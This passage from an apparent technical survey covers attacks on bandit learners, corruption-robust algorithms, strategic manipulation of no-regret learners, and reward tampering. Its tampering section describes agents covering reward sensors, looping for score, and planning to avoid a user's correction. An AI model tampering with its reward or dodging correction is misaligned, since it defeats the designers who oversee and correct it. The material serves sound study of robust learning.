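Decaying exploration makes such picks rare. With ε = min(1, 10/*t*), the learner makes about 125 random picks in a million rounds. Suppose the attacker wants it to prefer arm B, whose average reward is 0.4, to arm A, whose average reward is 0.7. About 62 of the random picks land on A, and the attacker must lower those rewards by an average of 0.3 each, or about 19 in total, leaving aside the safety margin. The learner loses nearly 300,000 in reward. With ε fixed at 0.1, about 50,000 random picks would land on A, and the attacker would have to lower rewards by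 about 15,000 in total. Exploring less reduces the reward the learner loses to random picks, but it also reduces the number of rewards the attacker has to falsify.

Jun and colleagues prove that against an exploration schedule of the form *cK*/*t*, the total change the attacker makes to the rewards grows only like log *T*, and the attacker doesn't need to know the schedule or the true averages. In one simulation with ε = 1/*t* and a gap of 0.1, the learner pulled the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without the attack. Raising the target's rewards would require a far larger total change, because the attacker would have to raise them in nearly every round.

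*Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) proves that no attack on this schedule can succeed with a much smaller total change to the rewards. The learner chooses the target greedily late in the run only if the better arm's observed average is lower than the target's. That average includes rewards from a number of random pulls proportional to log *T*, and the attacker must lower those rewards by about the gap between the two arms, on average.

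The attacker doesn't need to know which learning rule the learner uses. A learner with logarithmic regret pulls inferior arms only about log *T* times, so an attacker who makes every other arm look worse than the target has to alter only about log *T* rewards. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Liu and Shroff (2019) use this fact to design an attack that estimates the gaps between arms' mean rewards from the true rewards as they arrive. The attack succeeds with high probability against any learner whose regret is logarithmic with high probability.

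If a news site collects clicks by day and updates its learner at night, an attacker can edit the whole day's data at once. In each of 1,000 simulated trials with five arms, the attacker's edits gave the worst arm at least a 95 per cent chance of being chosen next. The edits amounted to less than 10 per cent of the size of the rewards for epsilon-greedy and less than 2 per cent for UCB.

In these attacks, the attacker can report any number, however low, but a click is either 0 or 1. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025) restricts the attacker to adding fake observations within a permitted range. Under a mild condition on that range, the attacker can still steer UCB, and the total manipulation needed also grows more slowly than *T*.

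### Corruption before the learner chooses

An attacker is weaker if it must act before it knows which arm the learner will pull. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) studies an attacker that sees the past and the learner's current probabilities of pulling each arm, but not the arm the learner is about to pull. The total corruption, *C*, is the sum over all rounds of the largest change to any arm's reward in that round.

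A learner that explores less over time is still vulnerable, because an adversary can deliberately cause belief inertia by corrupting the early rewards. Suppose the adversary turns every reward from A into 0 for the first 1,000 rounds, which takes about 700 units of corruption. A learner with ε = min(1, 10/*t*) will have pulled A about 29 times by then, and it needs about 38 uncorrupted pulls before A's average passes 0.4. Going by expected counts, it reaches that number only after about two million rounds, by which time it has lost more than 600,000 in reward.

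Lykouris and colleagues start from a rule that pulls the remaining arms in turn and permanently drops any arm whose average reward falls further below another's than chance would explain. A designer who knows the total corruption *C* can repair this rule by widening an arm's margin of error by *C*/*n* after *n* pulls, since that is the most the corruption can shift an average of *n* rewards.

If *C* is unknown, the learner runs about log~2~ *T* copies of the rule, called layers, and picks one at random in each round. It picks layer 1 about half the time, layer 2 a quarter, layer 3 an eighth, and so on. Layer 10 runs about once in 1,024 rounds, so on average it receives about 0.7 of the 700 units of corruption. The adversary can't target layer 10, because it must choose its corruption before the learner draws the layer. When a slow layer drops an arm, all faster layers drop it too, so a layer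 with little corruption eventually corrects the faster ones that the adversary has misled. Until then the learner mostly follows the fast layers, and the regret bound is *C* times the number of arms times the sum of the inverse gaps, apart from logarithmic factors.

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, obtain a bound in which *C* is added instead. Apart from logarithmic factors, it is

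$$KC+\sum_{i}\frac{1}{\Delta_i},$$

where Δ~i~ is the gap between the best arm and an inferior arm *i*. Their rule, BARBAR, works in epochs that grow longer, and it never drops an arm.

1. Estimate each arm's gap from the previous epoch alone.
2. Plan to pull each arm a number of times proportional to 1/gap², up to a limit that quadruples from one epoch to the next.
3. Pull the arms in random order, in those proportions.

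Because the order is random, corruption of *C* in an epoch of *N* rounds shifts each arm's average by at most about 2*C*/*N*, apart from ordinary noise. The rule then discards the old averages, so corruption in one epoch has little effect on later ones.

BARBAR has a weakness that explains the factor *K*. Suppose one arm pays 1 and nine others pay 0. If the adversary reports 0 for the best arm throughout an epoch, all ten arms look equally good. The rule then assigns each bad arm as many pulls as the best one, which makes the next epoch about ten times as long as it would have been and wastes nine-tenths of its pulls. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) fixes the length of every epoch in advance and gives the spare pulls to the arm that led in the previous epoch. Every epoch is then long enough for ten equal-looking arms,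 so the adversary needs ten times as much corruption to spoil a whole one. This reduces the corruption term from *KC* to *C*.

Hu and Chen say that an earlier method by Zimmert and Seldin has an equally good corruption term and a slightly better logarithmic factor, but that method must solve an optimisation problem in every round. *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) reports that a rule that adjusts the arms' probabilities directly has regret matching the lower bounds in both log *T* and *C*.

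A learner designed to resist manipulation can lose a lot of reward even when nobody is manipulating it. With the constants in Gupta and colleagues' proof and a permitted failure probability of 1 per cent, BARBAR would pull arm B about 290,000 times in a million rounds without manipulation, and lose about 88,000 in reward. Constants in proofs are usually conservative, so a designer could probably use smaller ones, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

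### Why some loss is unavoidable

No learner can avoid losing an amount on the order of *C*, even if it knows *C* in advance. Gupta and colleagues prove this with two arms, one that always gives a reward of 0 and one that always gives 1. In each of the first 2*C* rounds, the adversary tosses a coin and swaps the two rewards on heads, which uses about *C* units of corruption in total. The arms then look identical during those rounds, so the learner can only guess, and it loses *C* on average.

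This lower bound is for regret measured in true rewards. If regret were measured in reported rewards, Exp3 would keep its usual guarantee on the order of √*T* however large *C* was. In the coin-tossing example, its gains in the swapped rounds would make up for its losses in the honest ones. But clicks from bots are worth nothing to an advertiser, so Gupta and colleagues argue that regret should be measured in true rewards in such cases.

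### When the attacker sees the choice first

The layers and the random order both fail against an attacker who acts after seeing the learner's choice. In *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) count only changes to rewards that the learner sees, and prove that an attacker with a budget of *C* can always cause regret on the order of *KC*. The attacker uses its budget only when the learner pulls the arm the attacker wants to discredit. The learner doesn't know which arm that is, so it must test all *K* arms long enough to exhaust the budget.

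If the learner knows *C*, it can match this lower bound by widening its margins of error. If it doesn't, it must trade fast learning against resistance to attack. Wang and colleagues adapt earlier results to show that if a learner's regret is *R* when nobody interferes, an attacker with a budget on the order of *R* can make the learner's regret proportional to *T*. A logarithmic budget is therefore enough to defeat a learner with logarithmic regret. Their rule for unknown budgets has regret on the order of √(*KT*) + *KC*², apart from logarithmic factors. It gives up logarithmic regret when nobody interferes, but an attacker needs a budget on the order of √*T* to defeat it.

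Later work has not removed this conflict. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) notes that, against an attacker who sees the action, a learner that doesn't know the attacker's budget can't in general match the regret rate possible when the budget is known. The designer can safely overestimate the budget, but this may raise the regret bound.

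When the budget is known, the remaining gap has nearly closed, even for linear bandits, where an action's reward is a weighted sum of *d* features. Importance weighting, the correction that Exp3 uses, is especially vulnerable here because it magnifies falsified rewards from rarely picked arms as well as genuine ones. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) replaces it with an estimate that limits the magnification. Apart from logarithmic factors, regret is then at most on the order of √(*dT* log *K*) + *dC*, which matches the best known rate without corruption plus an unavoidable *dC*.

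A learner can be robust without deliberate exploration if the circumstances of its choices vary widely. Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020) prove this for linear problems in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*. In this setting, a purely greedy learner has close to the smallest possible extra regret, even without being given *C*. The variety replaces deliberate exploration, so the learner doesn't depend on a few exploratory pulls that an attacker could falsify.

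### A seller who plans ahead

Robust averages don't protect a learner from someone who changes the real rewards to exploit how it learns from past rewards. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2017) studies this problem for a seller who offers one item each round to a buyer that learns how to bid.

The buyer is mean-based, meaning that it rarely plays an action whose total past reward is clearly below the best. More exactly, in a run of *T* rounds, the buyer plays any action whose total trails the best by more than γ*T* with probability at most γ, where γ tends to zero as *T* grows. Some standard versions of Exp3 are mean-based. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) mentions two other mean-based rules: multiplicative weights, which applies softmax to past totals, and follow-the-perturbed-leader, which adds random noise to the totals and picks the highest.

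Epsilon-greedy with decaying exploration also qualifies if the learner sees after each round what every action would have earned. If it sees only the reward of the action it took, it may not qualify, because its averages can differ from the true ones when rewards change.

Suppose the item's value to the buyer varies randomly, and is 1/4 in half of all rounds, 1/2 in a quarter and 1 in a quarter. The buyer knows the current value and keeps a separate record for each value, but the seller doesn't know the current value. At a fixed price of 1/4 the buyer always buys, at 1/2 it buys half the time, and at 1 it buys a quarter of the time. All three prices bring in 1/4 per round, and no other fixed price does better.

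Now let the buyer bid either 0 or 1. A bid of 0 wins nothing and costs nothing, while a bid of 1 always wins the item. The seller charges nothing for a winning bid in the first half of the run and 1 in the second half. The buyer learns the charge only after bidding, so it chooses each bid using the results of its past bids.

| Value | Gain per win, first half | Gain per win, second half | Bids 1 until | Seller's revenue per round of the whole run |
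|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/4 | −3/4 | two-thirds of the run | 1/12 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | the end | 1/8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | the end | 1/8 |

When the value is 1/2, the buyer builds up a surplus in the first half and loses it over the whole second half, because it keeps bidding 1 while that bid still has the higher total reward. When the value is 1/4, the surplus runs out a third of the way through the second half. The seller earns 1/3 per round, compared with 1/4 at the best fixed price.

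The buyer has no regret in the ordinary sense. When its value is 1/2, it ends with nothing, but it would also have ended with nothing by always bidding 1 or always bidding 0. It would have kept its surplus if it had stopped bidding halfway through. At the same value, a learner with a constant step size of 0.1 would have stopped after seven costly wins, though it might not resist other pricing schemes.

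In the example, the buyer still keeps a surplus when its value is 1. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* proves that with more possible bids, each with its own cheap and expensive periods, the seller can collect, on average over a long run, arbitrarily close to the item's full value. The same scheme works for every distribution of values. Cai and colleagues extend the result to several buyers whose values come from the same distribution. The seller needs to know that the buyers are mean-based, but not which rule each one follows.

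All these buyers lose money by bidding more than the item is worth to them. Both papers also study mean-based buyers that never overbid. For a single such buyer, a seller can find the best auction by solving a simple linear program. Cai and colleagues identify formal obstacles to extending that method to several buyers.

### Beating the Stackelberg value

The same manipulation is possible in games with no prices. The natural benchmark is the Stackelberg value, which is the most a player can earn per round by committing to a strategy, possibly a random one, and letting the other player respond in its own best interest. If the responder is indifferent between actions, it picks the one that the committed player prefers. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) cites a proof by Deng, Schneider and Sivan that a strategist can always secure at least this value on average against a single learner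 whose average regret tends to zero. (The guarantee can fail with two learners, and a later section covers learners that meet each other.)

A strategist can sometimes earn much more against a mean-based learner. In the game below, the strategist picks a row and the learner a column. Each cell gives the strategist's payoff, then the learner's.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
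| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The strategist wants to play Down while the learner plays Right, but if it commits to Down, the learner plays Middle. To make Right as good as Middle for the learner, the strategist must play Up at least half the time, and its average payoff from Right is then at most 0. Left also gives the strategist 0, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

Suppose instead that the strategist plays Up for 500,000 rounds and then Down for 500,000, against a learner that sees what every action would have paid. In the first half the learner plays Left and earns 50,000. After the switch it keeps playing Left for 50,000 rounds, until it has lost those earnings. Right then has the highest total, at 0, because Middle would have lost 500,000 in the first half and makes this up only in the last round. The learner therefore plays Right for the remaining 450,000 rounds, and the strategist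 earns 900,000, an average of 0.9 per round over the whole game.

The learner ends with a total of 0 and, once again, no ordinary regret. Yet in every round in which it played Right, Middle would have paid 1 more. Swap regret measures this mistake:

$$\text{Swap regret}_T=\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(r_t(\pi(a_t))-r_t(a_t)\Big),$$

where π names a replacement for each action. Ordinary regret allows only one replacement for everything, whereas swap regret lets the replacement depend on the action that the learner took. In this game, replacing Right with Middle and keeping Left gives a swap regret of 450,000.

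### Learners that resist

A no-swap-regret learner is one whose swap regret grows more slowly than *T*. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) proves that a strategist playing against such a learner can't earn more per round than the Stackelberg value plus an amount that shrinks to zero as the run gets longer. In the rounds where the learner played Right, the strategist played some mixture of rows. If swap regret is negligible, Right must be close to the best response to that mixture, because otherwise the learner would have done better by replacing Right with another action in those rounds. The strategist therefore earned about what it would have earned by committing to the mixture, which can't exceed the Stackelberg value. The same argument applies to the learner's other actions, so the bound holds for the whole run.

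Ordinary no-regret learning gives the same protection to a learner with only two actions, because any useful replacement amounts to always playing one of them. With more actions, low swap regret is both necessary and sufficient for this protection. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that for any learner without low swap regret, there is a game in which a strategist can beat its own Stackelberg value by an amount proportional to *T*.

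Blum and Mansour devised a standard way to build such a learner. It runs one copy of a no-regret learner for each action, and each copy learns what to play in place of its action. In every round, the combined learner chooses action probabilities that would stay the same if each action were replaced as its copy recommends. If the learner in the game above had used this method, its copy for Right would have learned to recommend Middle soon after the learner began playing Right.

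According to *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024), a strategist's best long-run reply to a no-swap-regret learner is to play its Stackelberg strategy in every round. More elaborate schemes gain it nothing further in the long run, but it keeps the advantage of moving first and collects its full Stackelberg value.

*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) adds that the strategist's payoff can take a very long time to fall to the Stackelberg value. If an action is only 0.001 worse than the best reply, a learner can play it a million times with a swap regret of 1,000, and the strategist may gain a great deal in those rounds.

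The paper also points out that games with private information, and games with several moves, need conditions stronger than no swap regret. In the pricing example, for instance, the buyer has only two bids and no swap regret at each value, yet the seller earns 1/3 per round instead of 1/4. The buyer's mistake is visible only when its behaviour is compared across values. In the last third of the run, it no longer bids 1 when the item is worth 1/4, and in all those rounds a win costs 1. A buyer that looked at those rounds separately would see that it should also have stopped bidding when the item was worth 1/2.

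## What if the learner can corrupt its own reward signal?

A learner's own actions can also distort its reward signal, without any outsider. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, imagine a house robot that steps into the shower and short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. They also cite a real program, trained on a boat-racing game, that lost every race but learned to get a high score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly.

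Both cases involve two rewards. The true reward measures what the designer wants, and the observed reward is the number that reaches the learner.

### The theorem holds for the observed reward

Take a cleaning robot that gets its reward from a dirt sensor and has three actions.

| Action | Average true reward | Average observed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mop the floor | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Sweep the floor | 0.4 | 0.4 |
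| Cover the sensor | 0 | 1 |

An epsilon-greedy learner with ε = 1/*t* meets both GLIE conditions. Infinite exploration ensures that it tries covering the sensor, and greed in the limit ensures that it keeps doing so. Suppose it has mopped once successfully and its estimate for covering starts at 0, so that at first it can only choose covering at random. The probability that it has never covered the sensor is 7 per cent after 1,000 rounds and 0.7 per cent after a million. Covering always returns an observed reward of 1, so its average is 1 after a single try, while the average for mopping drops below 1 at the first failure. The robot then covers the sensor in nearly every round. Its average regret in observed rewards tends to zero, as the theorem guarantees, but it loses 0.7 per round in true reward.

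Exploring less would protect the robot only by luck. With ε = 1/*t*², the robot would never try the sensor in 54 per cent of runs, but the same schedule can leave a learner sweeping for ever when mopping is better.

Everitt and colleagues simulated a similar choice on a grid of 25 tiles. One goal tile had a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Over a million steps, Q-learning with ε fixed at 0.1 averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.009.

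Experiments have found similar failures in neural networks. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, used four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks with flawed rewards. In one robot task, an arm that should reach a target can collect a bonus of 50 by lingering near a hidden button. Ordinary learners exploited the flaws, although random behaviour rarely triggers those in the robot tasks. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) gave learners an extra "reset" action that tampers with their reward signal, and the number that solved the task fell from 20 out of 20 to 4. Late in training, the learners used the reset on only 7.9 per cent of steps, compared with 14.3 per cent for a purely random policy, so they had not simply settled on tampering. These results suggest that the problem extends to learners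 outside the theorem's conditions, which require a lookup table. They do not test the theorem, and because the experimenters chose tasks with known flaws, they do not show how common such flaws are elsewhere.

### Why more data of the same kind does not help

Everitt and colleagues define a corrupt reward Markov decision process as an ordinary one with a true reward between 0 and 1 for each state, plus a corruption function *C*~s~ that turns the true reward *Ṙ*(*s*) into the observed one:

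$$\hat R(s)=C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big).$$

In the shower, *C*~s~ returns 1 whatever the true reward is. In an uncorrupted state, it returns the true reward. The learner sees only the reward that *C*~s~ returns, but its regret depends on the true reward.

Their no-free-lunch theorem states that if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, no learner's worst-case regret can be less than half that of the worst possible learner.

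The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, in which every true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r* and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. In the robot's mirror world, mopping is worth 0.3, sweeping 0.6 and covering the sensor 1. (Perhaps the "sensor" is really a lamp that damages the floor.) The learner sees the same numbers in both worlds, so it behaves in the same way. If it earns *G* in the first world over *T* rounds, it earns *T* − *G* in the mirror world. Let *M* and *m* be the highest and lowest totals that any learner could earn in the first world. The two regrets add up to

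$$(M-G)+\big[(T-m)-(T-G)\big]=M-m,$$

so at least one of them is half of *M* − *m* or more. For the robot, *M* − *m* is 0.7 per round, and every learner loses at least 0.35 per round in one of the two worlds.

The learner cannot tell the worlds apart by observing for longer, because they produce the same observations with the same probabilities. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) gives a simple example with two buttons and a scorekeeper. If the reported payouts suddenly flip, either the buttons' payouts have swapped or the scorekeeper has started lying, and both explanations fit every later report.

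Knowing that corruption is rare may not be enough either. Everitt and colleagues consider a learner that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. Even when at most two states are corrupt and many are good, its average regret can be as high as 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of states that might be corrupt. The learner settles on the state its prior beliefs favour, and that state is the worst one in some world that would produce the same observations.

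### Checking a state from elsewhere

An ordinary learner sees a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it can't check an inflated reading against a second one. Decoupled feedback gives the learner information about one state while it is in another. For example, the house robot could ask someone in the kitchen how much it is worth for a robot to take a shower.

Suppose the learner receives corrupted feedback in at most *q* states. Everitt and colleagues prove that it can identify every true reward in finite expected time if it can reach any state from any other and can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2*q* states. With *q* = 2, observing a reward from five states is enough, because at most two can be wrong and the other three agree. The proof's bound on the time is very loose. For 25 states, four actions and an average of five steps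 between the two states furthest apart, the bound is about 3 × 10^11^ steps.

The condition assumes that errors depend on where the learner is when it receives the feedback. This is a reasonable assumption for faulty sensors. But a supervisor who wrongly believes that a covered sensor means a clean floor will give the same wrong answer in every room, so the majority vote will also be wrong.

The learner must also draw the right conclusion from the extra evidence. Nik Khah gave language models a verified record of one round's true payout next to the scorekeeper's report, which is enough to tell whether the scorekeeper is lying. A model with 72 billion parameters caught every lying scorekeeper, but it also called an honest one a liar 38 per cent of the time when nothing in the game had changed. It made this mistake more often when the record was of the sixth round than the fifth, although the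 choice of round has no bearing on the answer. The models had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, so the result may not hold for models that can reason in writing first.

### Asking about one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turns this idea into a learning rule. A supervisor rates actions by their overall consequences, so the learner doesn't need to add up later rewards. In each round, the learner takes one action and separately draws another, called the query, for the supervisor to rate. The learner then updates only its estimate for the query.

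Suppose the supervisor rates mopping, sweeping and covering the sensor at 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and covering the sensor adds 1 to any rating received in that round. A learner that asks about the action it has just taken receives 1 for covering the sensor and 0.7 for mopping. If the learner instead chooses at random which action to ask about, independently of the action it takes, and covers the sensor in a fifth of rounds, every estimate rises by 0.2 on average. The estimates become 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, which preserves the supervisor's order.

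In the Q-learning version, the rate of random actions in a state decays as 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of visits to that state, but the rate of random queries never falls below a fixed level. The learner divides each step size by the probability of the query it drew. Uesato and colleagues prove that the differences between estimates then converge to the differences between true ratings, so the greedy action is eventually the one the supervisor prefers.

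The division is necessary because the action and the query come from almost the same policy, which changes over time. When the learner favours tampering, it both tampers more and asks about tampering more, so the inflated ratings go mostly to the tampering action. In a two-action test with 100 runs of each method, the learner favoured the right action more than 80 per cent of the time in 98 runs, compared with 15 runs without the division and none without separate queries.

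They also tested neural networks in a simulated 3D world where the learner collects apples. The feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks that the learner can push.

| Learner | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning from approval, same action and query | 26% | 9.5 |
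| Q-learning with decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient with decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The detector had worked well on a learner that was not training against it, but the one trained against it found a way to move the blocks undetected. *REALab* (2020), which introduced this test world, cautions that it offers far fewer ways to tamper than the real world does, and that it makes tampering less likely because the blocks play little part in the task.

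The convergence proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every query, so it does not cover an action that raises only its own rating, such as persuading the supervisor that covering sensors is a good idea.

### Choosing at random among good options

Without a second source of feedback, the learner can avoid relying on the single highest observed reward. Everitt and colleagues adapt quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. Their learner visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there. It does not become greedy in the limit, so it is not a GLIE learner.

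The guarantee assumes that the learner can reach every state and stay in any of them, that at most *q* of the *N* states are corrupt, and that good states are common: at least a share 1 − δ of states have a reward of δ or more. The random pick then lands on an honest state with probability at least 1 − *q*/((1 − δ)*N*) and earns at least δ there. The best choice of δ is 1 − √(*q*/*N*), which gives

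$$\text{average regret}\;\le\;1-\big(1-\sqrt{q/N}\big)^2 .$$

If one state in a thousand is corrupt, δ is about 0.97 and the average regret is at most about 0.06.

The cleaning robot has too few good options for a bound like this to help. With δ = 0.6, it would mop or cover the sensor with equal probability. It would lose an average of 0.35 per round in both the original world and the mirror world, which is the minimum possible under the no-free-lunch argument.

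Ordinary random exploration gives weaker protection than a quantiliser because it chooses randomly among actions rather than states. If 99 actions lead to a corrupt state and one leads to a good state, softmax and epsilon-greedy nearly always end up in the corrupt state, while a quantiliser chooses each state with equal probability.

On the 25-tile grid with four goal tiles, quantilisers averaged a true reward of 0.67 to 0.77, compared with 0.009 for Q-learning. With one goal tile, they averaged only 0.05 to 0.38, depending on δ, although choosing between the goal and the corrupt tile with equal probability would give 0.45. Most tiles in the one-goal grid gave a reward of 0.1, so the assumption that good states are common did not hold. Everitt and colleagues also give a version of the quantiliser for problems where the learner must keep moving, but its guarantee is often weak and it needs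 far too much computation to be practical.

### Removing the incentive to tamper

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) examine which designs give an agent no reason to tamper with its reward, however capable it is. An agent can tamper with the reward function by changing the program that computes rewards or the feedback used to train that program. It can also feed the program false information, as the robot does when it covers its sensor.

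An agent gains nothing by rewriting its reward function if it judges every plan by the function it has now. But it may then resist corrections too. In one example, an agent is supposed to gather diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly favours rocks until the agent passes a user who corrects the function. The agent can also change the function itself by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary reward maximiser uses the tiles to make both rocks and diamonds rewarding, then collects both. An agent that judges plans by its current function, and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it instead plans as though its current function will govern all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user, and once corrected it gathers diamonds. Some analyses suggest that Q-learning may naturally plan in this second way, and some versions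 of SARSA in the first.

This result requires that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions and that rewards depend only on the state of the world. If other parties can read the function, the agent may have a reason to change it after all, for example to convince them that it will cooperate.

Another approach treats the user's feedback as evidence about an intended reward that the agent's actions cannot change. The agent then has a reason to seek better evidence, though it might do so by forcefully interrogating the user. The designer must also correctly specify how feedback relates to the user's intentions, or the agent may dismiss a genuine correction.

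Designers can guard against false information by basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest sensor reading. A robot that remembers covering its sensor would still believe that the floor is dirty. This works only if the agent's observations sometimes reveal the truth and the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. If the function misinterprets some beliefs, the agent can gain reward by holding them.

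A learner that explores at random can still tamper with its reward by accident and then learn from the inflated reward. Opryshko and colleagues therefore have the learner screen new experiences before learning from them. When a reward differs from what the learner predicted, it briefly trains two copies of itself, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both copies by its current estimates and discards the experience if including it lowers the score. The cleaning robot could still cover its sensor once, but it would reject that experience if its estimates gave a low score to a robot that no longer cleans.

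If those estimates are within *e* of the true return for both copies, the policy that results from accepting an experience is at most 2*e* worse than the one that results from leaving it out. In all seven tasks, the method performed about as well as a learner trained on the true reward. But it needs initial data free of tampering to make accurate estimates. In the robot tasks, random behaviour supplied this data because it rarely triggered the flaws. In the grid worlds, random exploration found the flaws quickly, so the researchers first had to build a version of each world without them. A designer can do this only for flaws that are already known.

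## What if rewards depend on what the learner did before?

In a hypothetical two-armed bandit, arm A gives a reward of 1 if the learner has not pulled it in the last two rounds and 0 otherwise, like a fruit tree that needs time to recover after picking. Arm B always gives 0.4. A learner that repeats the cycle A, B, B gets 1.8 every three rounds, or 0.6 per round.

An epsilon-greedy learner that averages rewards by arm does not find this cycle. After a run of B, a random pull of A gives a reward of 1, which can lift A's average above 0.4. The learner then keeps pulling A, gets 0 each time, and goes back to B once A's average drops below 0.4. A gives about three rewards of 0 for every two rewards of 1, so it averages about 0.4 per pull, the same as B. As random pulls become rarer, the learner settles on B, and in the long run it gets about 0.4 per round. Keeping ε at 0.1 forever makes no difference,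 because A's average still hovers around 0.4.

### Adding the history to the state

The averages fail because they combine rewards from three situations: the learner has just pulled A, it has pulled B once since then, or it has pulled B at least twice since then. A's reward is 0, 0 and 1 in these situations, respectively, and B's is always 0.4. If the learner treats the situations as separate states, each reward depends only on the state and the action, and the learner can get from any state to any other. The convergence theorem of Singh and colleagues then applies again. In this example the learner doesn't need to look ahead, because taking the action with the higher immediate reward in each state produces the cycle A, B, B.

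The designer has to know what to record. A learner that recorded only whether it pulled A in the last round still could not distinguish one pull of B from several, and would again earn about 0.4. Recording too much slows learning. If rewards may depend on the last *m* actions in any way, a learner with *K* arms needs a separate state for each of the *K*^*m*^ possible histories. With two arms and a memory of 20 rounds, that is more than a million states, and the learner must try both arms many times in each.

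### Counting how the environment would have reacted

Ordinary regret is a poor guide when rewards depend on the learner's past actions. A learner that has settled on B could have collected 1 from A in almost any single round, so its ordinary regret against always pulling A is close to 0.6 per round. But a learner that always pulled A would earn 1 in the first round and nothing afterwards.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose policy regret instead. Written for rewards, it is

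$$\text{Policy regret}_T=\max_{b\in\mathcal C}\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(b_1,\dots,b_t)-\mathbb E\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t),$$

where *r*~t~(*b*~1~, …, *b*~t~) is the reward in round *t* after the whole sequence of actions *b*~1~ to *b*~t~, the learner's own actions are *a*~1~ to *a*~T~, and 𝒞 is a set of alternative sequences chosen for comparison. If 𝒞 contains only constant sequences, the learner that settled on B has almost no policy regret, since always pulling B is the best of them. If 𝒞 also includes repeating cycles, its policy regret is 0.2 per round.

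Ordinary regret can also greatly understate a learner's losses. Arora and colleagues describe an adversary that gives every later action a reward of 0 if the learner's first action is *y*, and 1 otherwise. All actions have the same reward in any given round, so ordinary regret is zero. But a learner that starts with *y* with probability *p* earns about *pT* less on average over *T* rounds than one that never plays *y*.

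Every learner has some action it plays first with positive probability. The adversary can choose that action as *y*, and nothing the learner does later can change the outcome. So no learner can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than *T* against an adversary with unlimited memory.

A learner can keep its ordinary regret low by lowering the rewards of the alternatives. Suppose one action always reduces the reward of every action to 0 in the next round. A learner that repeats that action gets almost no reward, but its ordinary regret stops growing because no other action would have given a higher reward in those rounds.

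### Playing in blocks

The learner can avoid the loss if the adversary's memory is limited. Arora and colleagues call an adversary *m*-memory-bounded if each reward depends only on the current action and the previous *m* actions. They divide the run into blocks of τ rounds. An ordinary learning rule such as Exp3 picks one action for each whole block and receives only the block's average reward. After the first *m* rounds of a block, the rewards depend only on the action being repeated, so they are the same as if the learner had always played that action.

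If the ordinary rule has regret of at most *R*(*J*) over *J* decisions, the blocked version has policy regret, measured against constant sequences, of at most

$$\tau R\Big(\frac{T}{\tau}\Big)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau .$$

The first term is the regret from learning over fewer decisions, each of which lasts τ rounds. The second covers the rounds at the start of each block when rewards still depend on actions from the previous block, and the third covers an incomplete final block. Longer blocks increase the first term and reduce the second. For Exp3, *R*(*J*) is proportional to √*J*, so the best block length is proportional to *T*^1/3^ and the policy regret is on the order of *T*^2/3^.

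With two arms and a million rounds, the blocks last 47 rounds and the bound is about 21,000 × (*m* + 1). If the memory *m* is two rounds, the bound is about 64,000, compared with about 3,100 for ordinary Exp3 when rewards don't depend on past actions. The designer can run the method without knowing *m*, but the guarantee requires blocks longer than *m*.

In the opening example, a 47-round block of A averages about 0.02 and a block of B averages 0.4. The learner soon prefers B, so it still misses the cycle A, B, B. Arora and colleagues extend their guarantee to comparison sequences that change action a fixed number of times, but this cycle changes action in two of every three rounds. The designer could instead treat each of the eight three-round patterns as a single option and repeat the chosen pattern throughout a block. This works for short patterns, but with two actions the number of patterns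 doubles with every extra round.

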